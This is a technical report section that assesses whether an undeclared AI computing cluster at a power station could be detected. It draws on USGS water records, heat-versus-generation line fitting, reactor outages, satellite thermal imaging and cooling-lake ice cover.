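The US Geological Survey (USGS) has checked the water figures that operators report against its own estimates. It stopped estimating power stations' water consumption after 1995 because, as Diehl and colleagues explain, the available data were inconsistent and incomplete, and it resumed for 2010. Its method is the heat balance described earlier, which estimates the water a plant needed from its fuel and electricity figures. Each estimate has a minimum and a maximum, and a reported value outside that range is physically implausible for the plant.

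Harris and Diehl applied this method to 1,290 plants for 2010 and estimated withdrawals of 129 billion gallons a day, about 5,640 cubic metres a second. Operators had reported to EIA about 24% more withdrawal and about 8% less consumption than Harris and Diehl estimated. More than half of the electricity came from plants that had not reported plausible values for both withdrawal and consumption.

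Federal datasets disagree more about individual plants than about national totals. In *A comparison of three federal datasets for thermoelectric water withdrawals*, Harris and Diehl (2017) compared the model with two other federal datasets for the same year. The national totals ranged from 129 to 158 billion gallons a day. Adding up the smallest value for each plant gave 92 billion, and adding up the largest gave 196 billion. Errors at different plants partly cancel in a national total, but that doesn't help a verifier looking at one plant.

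Some of this is not error, because the datasets define withdrawal differently and the model covers only the water needed to condense steam. According to Harris and Diehl, about 32% of withdrawals occur while a plant generates no electricity, mostly at plants that keep their cooling pumps running so that they can start quickly. These plants report withdrawing far more water than their heat would require, and the extra water is hardly warmed. High reported withdrawals are therefore poor evidence of a hidden heat source.

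#### Errors in the fuel and electricity figures

In the 2015 round, Harris and Diehl also checked the model's inputs. Of the 1,061 non-nuclear plants, 271 had at least one month with an unrealistic ratio of electricity to fuel. At 57 plants the ratio was impossibly high, and 12 of those had reported electricity in months with no fuel. At 241 plants, fuel was used in months with zero or negative net generation, often because the plant was idling in reserve. Some plants had both problems.

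Leaving out these months changed the national total for condenser heat by only about 0.2%. But it changed the estimate by more than 5% at 28 plants, and 5% is the change that a 100 MW cluster makes at the example reactor. Harris and Diehl could correct only six of the 28 and found no consistent method for the rest.

Their check would not flag a cluster, because it looks for efficiencies that are too high or fuel burned with no electricity output. A 1,000 MW coal station that diverted 100 MW would appear to drop from 34.1% efficiency to 30.7%, which is normal for an old plant. The model would then count the missing 100 MW as heat sent to the condenser, which would raise its estimate of the water the station needed.

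USGS's *Thermoelectric-power water use reanalysis for the 2008-2020 period* (2023) extends the method to monthly estimates for 1,360 plants, again with plausible minimum and maximum values. USGS describes the estimates as independent of the water figures that operators report, but they still depend on fuel and electricity figures, most of which also come from the operators. Comparison with the reanalysis could therefore reveal a false water figure, but false fuel or electricity figures would distort the estimates themselves.

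The reanalysis may be most useful as a baseline. It ends in 2020, two years before the H100 went on sale, so few of its monthly estimates could include a large cluster of modern AI chips. An inspector could compare a station's recent figures with up to 156 earlier months, but would have to allow for changes in how the plant ran. USGS's *Water withdrawal and consumption trends for thermoelectric-power plants* (2025) attributes the national decline in water use over those years largely to the switch away from coal, and many surviving coal plants also ran less.

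### The power-cooling ratio

Sjöstedt, Rushforth and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Thermoelectric Power Plant Operations and Water Use Reporting Methods*, used operating hours to test the same federal records. Their power-cooling ratio is:

γ = (P ÷ C) ÷ h

P is the electricity generated in a month, C is the generator's summer capacity and h is the number of hours the cooling system ran. P ÷ C is the shortest time in which the generator could have produced that electricity, and dividing it by h gives the ratio P ÷ (C × h). A 1,000 MW unit that generates 360,000 MWh in a month has run for at least 360 hours, so if its cooling system ran for 720 hours, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio above 1 would mean the generator ran without cooling for some of the time. Sjöstedt and colleagues discarded those records, along with any in which the cooling ran more than ten times as long as the generator.

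They started with 157,452 monthly records for 2015 to 2020, from 434 plants with a single cooling system. The filter kept 83.78% of them and removed about 16%. The share removed depended on how the operator had obtained the water figures:

| Reporting method | Records | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 69,343 | 15.07% |
| Estimated | 69,496 | 17.36% |
| Permitted value, not measured | 1,113 | 26.59% |
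| Other | 3,026 | 32.58% |
| No method reported | 14,474 | 12.09% |

About as many records rest on estimates as on measurements. Some operators enter the amount their permit allows, which would be the same with or without a cluster. Sjöstedt and colleagues conclude that plants that measure their water are less likely to report implausible operations. But measured and estimated records differ by only about two percentage points, and records with no stated method did best. The plants using each method also differ in size and type, so the table is weak evidence that measurement makes a record more reliable.

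The study's stronger finding was that estimated withdrawals were consistently higher than measured ones. Average volumes could differ by orders of magnitude between reporting methods, even after adjusting for the electricity generated. In a statistical model of water consumption, the reporting method predicted the reported value about as well as the cooling technology did. A plant's switch from estimates to measurements could therefore look like a large change in the plant itself.

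The filter is a poor test for hidden heat because it compares hours. If a cluster took 100 MW from a station, the gross generation, capacity and cooling hours would not change, and neither would the ratio. The filter also discarded 77% of the nuclear records, mostly for the harmless reason that reactors run at full power for months, often slightly above their listed summer capacity, which pushes the ratio just past 1.

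Sjöstedt and colleagues add that finding every wrong value would require direct measurements at each plant. Of their records that passed the filter, 44% had no average intake temperature, a gap that matters for heat.

### France and China

There are fewer organisations to deal with in France, because EDF operates all of the country's power reactors. Each nuclear site has to publish an annual report that covers its discharges, and the regulator sets temperature limits for each site. At river stations, these limits can apply to the river after the discharge has mixed with it. EDF may use the heat the reactors reject and the river's flow to calculate how much the river warms. If it works out the rejected heat from reactor power, the calculation would leave out the heat from a computing cluster.

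The electricity records are more promising. The European grid operators' public platform gives the hourly output of individual generating units of 100 MW or more. EDF also publishes notices when it reduces a reactor's output, including when it does so because of river temperature. An inspector could use those notices for the hot-river test described earlier.

China also requires power stations to hold discharge permits and monitor themselves, and it publishes permits and some monitoring results online. These focus on chemical pollutants, especially from chimneys. China does not publish hourly output for individual units or monthly cooling tables like EIA's. A foreign verifier could ask for this data under an agreement, but would have little public data to compare it with. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent of the USGS studies for either country, so the normal level of error in their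 records is unknown.

### How large a discharge would stand out

Peer and Sanders provide a rough scale for comparing stations. In the 2014 data, 28 American nuclear plants with once-through cooling and no pond withdrew between 21,214 and 56,713 gallons per megawatt-hour, or 80 to 215 cubic metres. If each plant discarded two megawatts of heat per megawatt of electricity, its cooling water would warm by about 21 °C at the lowest flow and 8 °C at the highest. Differences in pumps, design and reporting explain the range without any hidden load.

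The worked example's reactor withdraws 172 cubic metres per megawatt-hour. If it supplied a 100 MW cluster and kept its flow unchanged, the ratio would rise to 191, still within the normal range. The cluster would have to reach about 200 MW to give the station the highest ratio in the group. A station at the median of 144 cubic metres could supply about 330 MW before reaching that level. If the cluster used outside power and the flow stayed the same, the ratio would not change, whatever the cluster's size.

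The gap between reported and modeled water withdrawals leads to a similar conclusion. The national total that operators reported for 2010 was 24% above the modeled total. A 24% error in the heat discharged at the example reactor would be 480 MW. At Greenidge, where the condenser receives about 170 MW, it would be about 40 MW. These figures only illustrate scale, because the 24% is a national difference in water withdrawals and much of it is unrelated to heat.

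For a single large reactor, published water records would probably not reveal a cluster much smaller than 200 to 500 MW (200,000 to 500,000 H100s at one kilowatt each), unless the operator had measured both flow and temperature carefully over several years. The grid operator would easily notice that much power missing from the station's exports, so the water records would add little unless the cluster had its own supply. A 10 MW cluster changes the reactor's heat discharge by 0.5%, which is far below the errors in these records. Better meters on site could detect much smaller changes, and comparing a station with its own past records could remove some of the error caused by differences between plants.

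### When the suspect keeps the records

All these estimates assume that errors in the records are ordinary mistakes. A state hiding a cluster would have a reason to falsify the records, and the operator who reads the thermometer would often be hosting the cluster. The regulator and the statistical agency that receive the reports belong to the same state. Water records without anomalies would therefore be weak evidence that no cluster existed.

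An anomaly would also be weak evidence of a hidden data center. About a quarter of the non-nuclear plants in the 2015 study had at least one month of impossible or unexplained fuel and electricity figures, and nobody suspects those plants of hiding computers. An inspector who treated every such month as suspicious would have to investigate 271 plants in one country.

The records are harder to falsify when another party holds a copy. Grid companies meter the station's electricity exports and fuel suppliers keep invoices, so if the station powers the cluster, the operator's figures have to agree with both. If the power comes from outside, the host can report its fuel and exports truthfully and falsify only the water figures. The electricity supplier would still have a record of the extra power, but an inspector would first have to know which supply line to ask about.

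River gauges provide some independent data on water temperature. For 2015, Harris and Diehl found 1,328 USGS gauges with usable monthly temperatures, 864 of them for all twelve months. Most are not placed to measure a particular power station's discharge, and mixing soon reduces the temperature rise. In a river that carries 200 cubic metres a second, the example reactor would warm the water by 2.4 °C and the 100 MW cluster would add 0.12 °C.

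## What happens when the host plant changes load or shuts down

An inspector with a single heat reading from a large station cannot tell whether an extra 100 MW comes from a cluster or a faulty meter. A series of readings is more informative, because the host's waste heat rises and falls with its output, while a cluster's heat can stay constant. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data center of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws its 10 MW continuously. Its chips would not have to slow down if the reactor next door dropped to half power.

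### Fitting a line

The test is to plot the heat a site discharges against the electricity it generates, one point per day, and fit a straight line:

H = a + b × G

H is the heat discharged and G is the gross generation, which includes any electricity used on the site. The slope b is the heat added by each megawatt generated, about 2 for the worked example's reactor. The offset a is the heat that would remain at zero generation. The table leaves out the station's own electricity use and assumes constant efficiency.

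| Reactor output | Electricity generated | Heat without a cluster | Heat with a 100 MW cluster | Exports if the host supplies the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW | 2,100 MW | 900 MW |
| 50% | 500 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,100 MW | 400 MW |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 MW | −100 MW (bought from the grid) |

The cluster adds 5% to the heat at full power and 10% at half power, and it produces all of the heat when the plant generates nothing. The line of heat against generation keeps its slope of 2 and moves up by 100 MW, wherever the cluster gets its electricity. If the host supplies the cluster and heat is plotted against exports instead, the line through the last two columns meets the heat axis at 300 MW. At zero exports, the station still generates 100 MW for the chips and discards 200 MW of heat, and the chips release another 100 MW.

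Real turbines convert a smaller share of their heat into electricity at part load, so an offset appears even without a cluster. If the reactor's efficiency fell from 33.3% to 31% at half power, it would generate 465 MW and discharge 1,035 MW. A line through that point and the full-power point gives a discharge of nearly 200 MW at zero output. An inspector would therefore have to compare the line with one from the station's earlier years, or measure the discharge at zero output instead of extrapolating.

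### Which errors shrink with more readings

Suppose each daily heat figure is wrong by about 100 MW at random, which is half a degree in the worked example's temperature rise. Averaging reduces random error in proportion to the square root of the number of readings. For the offset there is a second factor, the spread of the host's output:

standard error of a = (σ ÷ √n) × √(1 + m² ÷ s²)

σ is the error of one reading, n the number of readings, m the average output and s the standard deviation of output. The table is for a station that spends half the days at each of two output levels, and a cluster counts as revealed when the offset is twice its standard error.

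| Output levels | Standard error after 100 days | Days needed for 100 MW | Days needed for 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 14 MW | 8 | 800 |
| 100% and 50% | 32 MW | 40 | 4,000 |
| 100% and 95% | 390 MW | 6,100 | 610,000 |

Real stations would need more days than this, because a spell of hot or windy weather pushes several readings the same way.

Constant errors do not shrink. A thermometer that reads 0.1 °C too high at the outfall adds 20 MW to the measured heat on every day the pumps run at full flow, and this appears as an offset in the fitted line. A flow meter that reads 5% high is less harmful here because its error is proportional to the heat. It raises 2,000 MW to 2,100 MW but leaves zero at zero, so it changes the slope without changing the offset of a clean station.

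The test can go badly wrong when output barely varies. Parker and Garrett (2002), in *Final MTI Data Report*, reproduce the daily log for August 2000 from the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, where a reactor and a smaller coal unit shared a cooling lake. Their combined output stayed between about 800 and 850 MW. The logged flow and temperatures give between 1,250 and 1,450 MW of heat, and a line fitted to the 31 days has a slope of only 0.2 and an offset of about 1,150 MW, with a standard error of about 450 MW. The large offset came from the weather and from output that varied too little to determine the slope, not from a hidden load.

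The log also gives the same total flow for every day, about 37 cubic metres a second, which suggests that the operator entered the pumps' rated flow. Its average heat is 1,350 MW, while *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery*, by Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues, gives roughly 1,800 MW for the same plant. Another year of entries made the same way would not close this gap, which may arise because the warmer thermometer is at the far end of the 6.2-kilometre discharge canal, where the water has already lost some heat.

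Garrett and colleagues found a similar weakness in a different line, which relates a lake's heat loss per square metre to small temperature variations on its surface. The slopes for Robinson and for Comanche Peak in Texas agreed within 3%, but the offsets were +102 and −52 watts per square metre respectively. Over the lake's 9.2 square kilometres, Robinson's offset amounts to about 940 MW.

### When the reactor stops

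A refuelling outage puts the host at zero, but a stopped reactor is not quite cold. The radioactive fragments of split atoms keep releasing decay heat, which a standard formula approximates:

P = 0.0622 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P₀ is the thermal power before the shutdown, t is the time since the shutdown in seconds, and T is how long the reactor had been running, also in seconds. After a year at 3,000 MW thermal, the reactor gives off about 30 MW one hour after shutdown, 13 MW after a day, 7 MW after a week and 4 MW after a month. Decay heat would not explain a discharge that stayed at 100 MW through the outage.

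The cluster's heat would also be easy to measure if the operator turned off the main pumps. According to the Clean Air Task Force (2026), a shut reactor typically needs less than 5% of its normal cooling flow, which in the worked example is at most 2.4 cubic metres a second. At that flow, 100 MW would warm the water by 10 °C instead of half a degree, and 10 MW would warm it by 1 °C. A half-degree thermometer error would then correspond to 5 MW instead of 100 MW, so one careful reading could show what takes weeks to show with the fitted line. But Harris and Diehl found that some stations leave their pumps running while they generate nothing, and then the cluster's half degree is as hard to measure as before.

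At a station with cooling towers, makeup water use during an outage can reveal a hidden cluster. The reactor's evaporation of 823 litres a second stops, but a 100 MW cluster on the same circuit would keep evaporating up to 41 litres a second. The grid meter can also reveal a cluster that normally runs on the reactor's generator, because it would have to buy 100 MW during the outage, when a station's own needs are usually a few tens of megawatts at most.

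A nuclear plant still gives off heat during an outage. Spent fuel in the storage pool releases a few megawatts, maintenance equipment and pumps add more, and some sites run a boiler for heating. An inspector without heat figures from earlier outages could mistake a 10 MW cluster for these sources.

### How often hosts stop

American reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months. According to Air Freight News' *EIA product highlight* (2023), the work can take as few as 10 days, although about a month is more usual. Outsiders know the dates because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes the power level that each operator reports every morning. A June 2026 edition of the NRC's *Power Reactor Status Report* lists 15 of the 18 reactors in the agency's western region at exactly 100%. When most reactors run at full power, their output varies too little to be of much use for fitting a line.

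Outages also cluster. Using NRC figures, Poleg calculates in *A Year of Nuclear Fleet Slowdowns* that average reactor power fell to 79.3% in one week of October 2025 and 79.5% in one week of April 2026, though he cautions that a single year cannot establish a pattern. Rivers cool quickly in October and warm quickly in April, so an inspector comparing river temperatures before and after a shutdown would need a control site to account for the seasonal change.

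Partial reductions add some data points between full power and zero. A Minnesota reactor that cut its output to about 38% because the river was hot, described in Industrial Info Resources' *Rising Temperatures Could Cause More Unplanned Outages at Nuclear Plants*, would have supplied one. *Neutron-induced background in the CONUS experiment* (2019), a study of neutron levels inside a German reactor building, mentions that thermal power varied with low holiday demand and competing renewable generation. Start-ups and shutdowns are more useful because they take the reactor through every power level in a short time. *Stand-off nuclear reactor monitoring with neutron detectors for safeguards and non-proliferation applications* fitted a line to neutron counts from such periods at a Canadian research reactor and found little scatter, even without correcting for the weather. Cooling water temperature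 would follow changes in power more slowly, with a lag of days at a station with a pond.

Coal and gas stations vary their output far more than reactors do. American reactors generate over 90% of what they could in a year, coal stations a little over 40% and combined-cycle gas stations nearly 60%. Many coal units stop for days or weeks at a time, and they have no decay heat. But they burn some fuel while idling in reserve, so they can still give off heat when generating no power. Aluminium smelters can vary their power by only about 5% either way, so the line test is nearly useless for them.

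### Plumes before and after a shutdown

*Using Limnological and Optical Knowledge to Detect Discharges from Nuclear Facilities*, by Borstad, Brown and colleagues, proposes using thermal images in nuclear inspections to check whether a declared reactor is running. It reports water 3 to 4 °C warmer at one outfall of Canada's Bruce station than elsewhere on the shore. An inspector looking for a hidden cluster would instead look for a warm plume on a day when the reactor is off.

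No published study seems to have looked for a leftover load of this kind, but several have compared a plant's surroundings with and without its discharge. The longest, *Contextualizing Thermal Effluent Impacts in Narragansett Bay Using Landsat-Derived Surface Temperature* (Benoit and Fox-Kemper, 2021), covers the Brayton Point coal station in Massachusetts, which used to release 44 petajoules of heat a year, about 1,400 MW on average, into Mount Hope Bay. The discharge ended in October 2011, when two cooling towers took over, and the station ran until 2017. The study used 582 satellite images from 1984 to 2021 and subtracted the temperature of the wider bay from each to cancel out weather and regional warming. Relative to the wider bay, water near the outfall was 0.62 °C cooler in 2013–2020 than in 2003–2010, and 1.04 °C cooler than in 1993–2000, when the effect of the discharge was greatest.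 A control area with no direct discharge barely changed.

Benoit and Fox-Kemper's satellite temperature readings had both random error and bias. A single corrected reading could still be off by 1.3 to 1.9 °C, but averaging eight years of them reduced the uncertainty to about 0.2 °C. The raw readings were also too cold by 3.4 °C on two of the satellites and 1.9 °C on the third. Averaging could not remove this bias, so they corrected it by comparing the readings with 1,261 buoy measurements.

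Masuda (2020), in *Tropical fishes vanished after the operation of a nuclear power plant*, measured the bottom temperature on each winter dive two kilometres from the outfall of Japan's four Takahama reactors. It averaged 13.6 °C while the plant ran and 10.6 °C after it stopped in February 2012. Two other sites cooled by only 0.5 and 0.7 °C between the same periods. At the Takahama site, the temperature fell by 1.4 °C in the eight days around the shutdown. For Switzerland's Mühleberg reactor there is only a forecast of 0.3 °C of cooling downstream, from EPFL's *Water temperatures set to drop after the Mühleberg nuclear plant closes* (2017).

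Dividing each change by the heat removed gives a rough idea of what a cluster would do in the same water.

| Place | Heat removed | Cooling | Cooling per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brayton Point, near the outfall | 1,400 MW | 1.04 °C | 0.07 °C |
| Mount Hope Bay as a whole | 1,400 MW | 0.53 °C | 0.04 °C |
| Takahama, 2 km away | up to 6,800 MW | about 2.4 °C more than the other sites | 0.04 °C |
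| Mühleberg, downstream | about 700 MW | 0.3 °C (forecast) | 0.04 °C |

The Brayton Point row uses the years of greatest effect, and the 0.2 °C uncertainty there corresponds to about 270 MW. Heat from a 100 MW cluster would therefore be undetectable in open water even after years of images, so the measurement has to be made at the outfall, before the heat has spread. The shape of the plume can't replace that measurement, because *How Much Is Too Little to Detect Impacts?*, a study of Brazil's Angra reactors, notes that a plume's extent changes with tide and wind as well as with output.

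### Where the test fails

Many sites have several units and seldom stop them all. On the June morning in the NRC's list, South Texas 2 was at zero and South Texas 1 was at 100%. The running reactor's heat then hides the cluster's, which is again a few per cent of the total. Separate outfalls make the cluster's heat easier to detect. Kudankulam in India has one for each of its two reactors. Rajeev, Sushmitha and colleagues sampled the sea there monthly for a year for *Thermal discharge-induced seawater warming alters richness, community composition and interactions* (2021). The outfall areas were up to 6.5 °C warmer than the control areas, but no warmer in the months when the plant was off.

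Readings also have to be frequent enough to catch the outage. The usable images of Narragansett Bay came 23 days apart on average, so a ten-day refuelling could fall between two of them. Monthly records include every outage but average it with the days of normal operation. Suppose the example reactor runs for 20 days, then stops for 10 and cuts its flow to 5%. The month's average temperature rise is 6.7 °C and its average flow is 33 cubic metres a second. Multiplying these averages gives about 910 MW, but the true average is about 1,330 MW. The product is too low because the warm days were also the days of high flow. Daily readings avoid this error, and hourly ones would also cover the start-up. The monthly condenser heat that USGS publishes would be unsuitable at any frequency, because USGS calculates it from fuel and generation, and a line fitted to it would only reproduce that calculation.

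The worst case for an inspector is a cluster that shuts down when its host does, because it leaves no heat to find during the outage. The cost is modest at a reactor, where a 30-day outage every 18 months takes up about 5% of the cluster's running time and a training run can resume afterwards. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, so a 100 MW cluster would hold about 77,000, worth about $2.4 billion at 2025 prices. If the chips last five years, a month of idleness wastes about $40 million of their value.

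A cool outfall during refuelling is weak evidence that no cluster exists, because a cluster could stop for the outage and lose little computing time. It is stronger evidence at a coal station that stands idle for half the year, where stopping with the host would halve the computing. If a reactor often runs at part load, an inspector can also plot its waste heat against generation on those days and extend the line to zero generation. If a cluster stopped only for refuelling, the line would reach a value about 100 MW higher than the reading taken during the outage.

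## Thermal images from aircraft and satellites

A state hiding a cluster can falsify the outfall temperature or keep inspectors from measuring it, but it cannot stop satellites from passing overhead. Some satellites take thermal infrared images, which show the heat radiation that surfaces give off. Analysts have long used such images to check whether nuclear plants are running. An undeclared cluster is harder to detect, because the site hosting it is openly running and analysts must determine whether it gives off slightly more heat than it should.

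### From radiation to temperature

A surface radiates more heat as it gets hotter:

S = ε × σ × T⁴

S is the radiation in watts per square metre, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε is the emissivity, the fraction of the theoretical maximum that the surface radiates. Near 27 °C a square metre gives off about 460 watts, and warming it by one degree adds only 6 watts. To detect a difference of half a degree, a sensor has to measure the radiation to better than 1%.

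Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, explain why thermal images are much coarser than photographs. Air blocks much of the radiation from objects at everyday temperatures but lets some through at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, about 20 times longer than those of visible light. A telescope that resolves one metre in a photograph therefore resolves about 20 metres in a thermal image.

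Differences in emissivity can also be mistaken for differences in temperature. Zhang and von Hippel calculate that a 1.3% difference in emissivity looks like a difference of 1 °C. The error is a serious problem for roofs, which vary in material, and a smaller one for water, whose emissivity is high and nearly constant.

The air between the satellite and the ground absorbs some of the thermal radiation from the ground and adds some of its own. The US Department of Energy's Multispectral Thermal Imager (MTI), a research satellite launched in 2000, recorded several thermal wavelengths so that analysts could estimate and remove this effect. Los Alamos National Laboratory derived the correction from simulations of 380 different atmospheres.

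Pendergast and Kurzeja (2002), in *Assessment of MTI Water Temperature Retrievals with Ground Truth*, compared 34 of the corrected images with buoys in the cooling lake of the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas. After allowing for the buoys' own errors, they found an average error of 1.2 °C in open water and 1.8 °C near the shore. One of the satellite's three detector arrays had larger errors, about 4 °C.

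For the reactor in the worked example, a temperature error of 1.8 °C corresponds to about 360 MW of heat. Some of that error cancels if the analyst subtracts the intake temperature from the outfall temperature in the same image, because the radiation from both points passes through similar air. Less of it cancels if different detector arrays recorded the two points.

A thermal image shows only the top fraction of a millimetre of the water. Evaporation can make this skin up to 1.5 °C cooler than the water beneath it, and Pendergast and Kurzeja allowed for a difference of 0.5 °C in summer and 1 °C in winter. Warm water tends to float, so a surface discharge is easy to see, but water released near the bottom may mix with cooler water before it reaches the surface. The image does not show how deep the warm layer is or how fast it moves. Borstad and colleagues therefore write that estimating a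 plant's thermal output requires its cooling-water flow as well as its discharge temperature.

### From temperature to heat

At a cooling pond an analyst can estimate the heat without the flow, because nearly all of it leaves through the surface. Zhang and von Hippel give a formula for the pond area a plant needs, which can be rearranged to give the heat:

P = K × A × (Td − Ti) ÷ ln r, with r = (Td − Te) ÷ (Ti − Te)

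P is the heat, and K and A are the same as in the earlier pond formulas. Td and Ti are the water temperatures at the discharge and the intake, and Te is the temperature the pond would have without the plant. Zhang and von Hippel put K between 20 and 40 watts, depending on wind, temperature and humidity, so the 40 watts assumed earlier is at the top of their range.

One example is the cooling pond at Chernobyl, with a discharge at 35 °C, an intake at 25 °C and a natural temperature of 20 °C. For a pond of 20 square kilometres, these temperatures imply 5,500 MW of heat if K, the heat lost per square metre for each degree above the natural temperature, is 30 watts. The estimate is 3,600 MW if K is 20 watts and 7,300 MW if it is 40. If the natural temperature were 21 °C, the middle estimate would fall by about 670 MW. An analyst can therefore tell from a single image that several reactors are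 running, but not whether a 100 MW cluster is running beside them.

Zhang and von Hippel's check has a similar margin. They calculate that a pond needs 3.7 square kilometres for each 1,000 MW of waste heat. Chernobyl's 8,000 MW would therefore need about 30 square kilometres, but they give the result as 20 and call it roughly consistent with the satellite image.

### Sensors past and present

A hot object smaller than a pixel, the patch of ground that one reading covers, still raises the pixel's average. Zhang and von Hippel give a condition for detecting it:

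A × (T − Tb) ≥ Ap × ΔT

A is the object's area, T − Tb is how much hotter the object is than its background, Ap is the area of the pixel and ΔT is the smallest temperature difference the sensor can detect. The right-hand side is the sensor's threshold, in square metres times degrees. A sensor with a lower threshold can detect smaller or cooler objects.

| Sensor | Thermal pixel | Smallest difference | Threshold (m² × °C) | Time between passes | Status |
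|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 5 | 120 m | 0.5 to 1 °C | 7,000 to 14,000 | 16 days | Retired |
| Landsat 7 | 60 m | 0.5 to 1 °C | 2,000 to 4,000 | 16 days | Retired |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | about 0.1 °C | about 1,000 | 8 days for the pair | Current Landsat satellites |
| ECOSTRESS | about 70 m | about 0.1 °C | about 500 | a few days, at varying hours | On the International Space Station since 2018 |
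| HotSat-1 | 3.5 m | not given with its images | unknown | unknown | Failed in December 2023 |

The figures for Landsat 5 and 7 come from Zhang and von Hippel. ECOSTRESS is a NASA instrument that measures heat stress in plants. It takes images at varying hours, including at night, when the sun isn't warming roofs. HotSat-1 belonged to SatVu, a British company, which planned to launch a replacement in 2026. Spy satellites may resolve much finer detail. Zhang and von Hippel cite reports that the American KH-12 resolves 10 centimetres in visible light, and estimate that the same optics could resolve two metres in thermal infrared.

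Zhang and von Hippel estimate that cooling towers at a Siberian reactor site shed about 0.3 MW through each square metre of opening and release air 14.5 °C warmer than their surroundings. At those values, a stand-alone 100 MW cluster with its own towers would need about 330 square metres of opening. Multiplying that area by the temperature difference gives 4,800 on the threshold scale, which Landsat 8 could detect but Landsat 5 could not. A 10 MW cluster would reach only 480, about half of Landsat 8's threshold and close to that of ECOSTRESS. Detection is harder in practice because the ground's temperature varies by more than a tenth of a degree. Beside a reactor whose towers shed 2,000 MW, the 100 MW cluster would add 4,800 to a signal of about 97,000.

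Clouds also limit thermal imaging. The MTI photographed five American power plants for about two years, but Garrett reports only 10 to 33 clear images for analysis. He considers continuous monitoring by satellite or aircraft unfeasible and proposes filling the gaps with computer simulations of the water. But a simulation has to assume how much heat the plant discharges, so it cannot independently confirm that figure between images.

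### Measuring heat from the pattern on a lake

The Savannah River laboratory, which ran the ground measurements for the MTI, also tried a way of measuring heat loss that does not need an accurate temperature. Water that cools at the surface sinks and warmer water rises to replace it, leaving a pattern of warm and cool patches. The faster a lake loses heat, the stronger the contrast between patches. In a one-metre-long laboratory tank, other researchers had found that the standard deviation of the surface temperature, a measure of this contrast, rose in proportion to the heat loss.

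Garrett and colleagues tested the relationship on two cooling lakes. Lake Robinson receives about 1,800 MW over 9.2 square kilometres, and the lake at Comanche Peak about 4,500 MW over 13.3. They mounted a thermal camera on a six-metre mast on a boat and took 515 images at Robinson and 660 at Comanche Peak. A floating weather station nearby recorded the wind, humidity and temperatures they used to calculate the heat loss independently, which ranged from 200 to 1,400 watts per square metre.

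Garrett and colleagues filtered out camera noise and the broad temperature gradients at the edges of the discharge plume, and adjusted for the camera's height. Wind was the largest problem, because it breaks the patches into small streaks along its direction. Correcting for wind raised the R-squared of a straight-line fit to heat loss at Robinson from 0.34 to 0.79. The R-squared was 0.59 at Comanche Peak, which they attribute to stronger winds and breaking waves, and 0.70 for both lakes together.

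These are good results for a new method, but a cluster's signal is tiny compared with the method's error. A heat output of 100 MW adds about 11 watts per square metre when spread over the whole of Lake Robinson, and 7.5 at Comanche Peak. On the combined line, an extra 11 watts per square metre changes the standard deviation of the surface temperature by about 0.005 °C. If the measured heat losses were spread evenly between 200 and 1,400 watts per square metre, an R-squared of 0.70 would leave a typical error of about 190 watts per square metre in each image.

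It would take more than a thousand independent images to average out an error of that size, and images taken a minute apart in the same weather are not independent. Averaging would not reduce the constant offsets between the two lakes, described earlier. The method is hard to use from satellites, because a 20-metre pixel blurs the patches together. The laboratory also took thousands of images from helicopters, and its initial analysis found the same relationship.

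### A lake that partly freezes

Ice is a better indicator of small heat loads, at least in cold places. In *Thermodynamics of Partially Frozen Cooling Lakes*, Garrett, Casterline and Salvaggio studied the cooling lake of a power plant at Midland, Michigan, during the winter of 2008–2009. The lake covers 3.7 square kilometres and usually receives 200 to 500 MW of heat. They estimated the ice cover on 16 days from aircraft images and ground observations, and simulated it for the whole winter. The simulation accounted for 85% of the variation in the measurements.

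They then reran the simulation with different heat loads.

| Heat load | Average ice cover over the winter |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Half the actual load | 75% |
| Actual load | 56% |
| Twice the actual load | 20% |
| Three times the actual load | 6% |

The relationship is nearly linear because of a feedback. Open water lost 5.6 times as much heat per square metre as the ice-covered parts, so if too much of the lake freezes, heat builds up and melts some of the ice. If too little freezes, the lake cools faster and more ice forms.

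If the actual load averaged 350 MW, a 100 MW cluster would reduce the winter's average ice cover by about 10 percentage points, and a 10 MW cluster by about one. The simulated average ice cover ranged from 60% to 70% depending on the assumed snow depth and heat radiation from the sky, compared with a measured 64% on the days with observations. The effect of a 100 MW cluster is therefore near the smallest change the method can detect, and that of a 10 MW cluster is well below it.

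An analyst would also need an independent record of the host's own heat, which varied by more than 100 MW. They would need a whole winter of images too, because the weather raised the ice cover from about 5% to 91% between 16 and 24 February. The effect would be smaller at a lake that receives more heat per square metre, and Robinson receives about twice as much as Midland. But the analyst would not need a thermal sensor, because ice shows in an ordinary photograph.

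### Uranium plants that turned electricity into heat

The closest precedent for finding a data center by its heat is the gaseous-diffusion plant, which enriched uranium by repeatedly pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. Like a data center, such a plant turned almost all of its electricity into heat. More than 90% was converted as the compressors squeezed the gas, and cooling towers or river water carried the heat away.

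Zhang and von Hippel wanted to know whether commercial satellites could confirm that states had stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. They collected images of reactors and enrichment plants of very different sizes.

| Site | Heat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two Savannah River reactors, South Carolina | over 2,500 MW each | Aircraft images showed hot streams about 4 km long |
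| Portsmouth diffusion plant, Ohio | typically about 1,000 MW | Landsat 5 showed hot roofs and vapour plumes |
| Lanzhou diffusion plant, China | up to 86 MW | Landsat 5 did not show the building, which may not have been running |
| Brookhaven research reactor, New York | 60 MW | Landsat 5 gave no convincing sign of operation |
| Kahuta centrifuge plant, Pakistan | 0.1 to 0.5 MW | Too small for civilian thermal sensors, by calculation |

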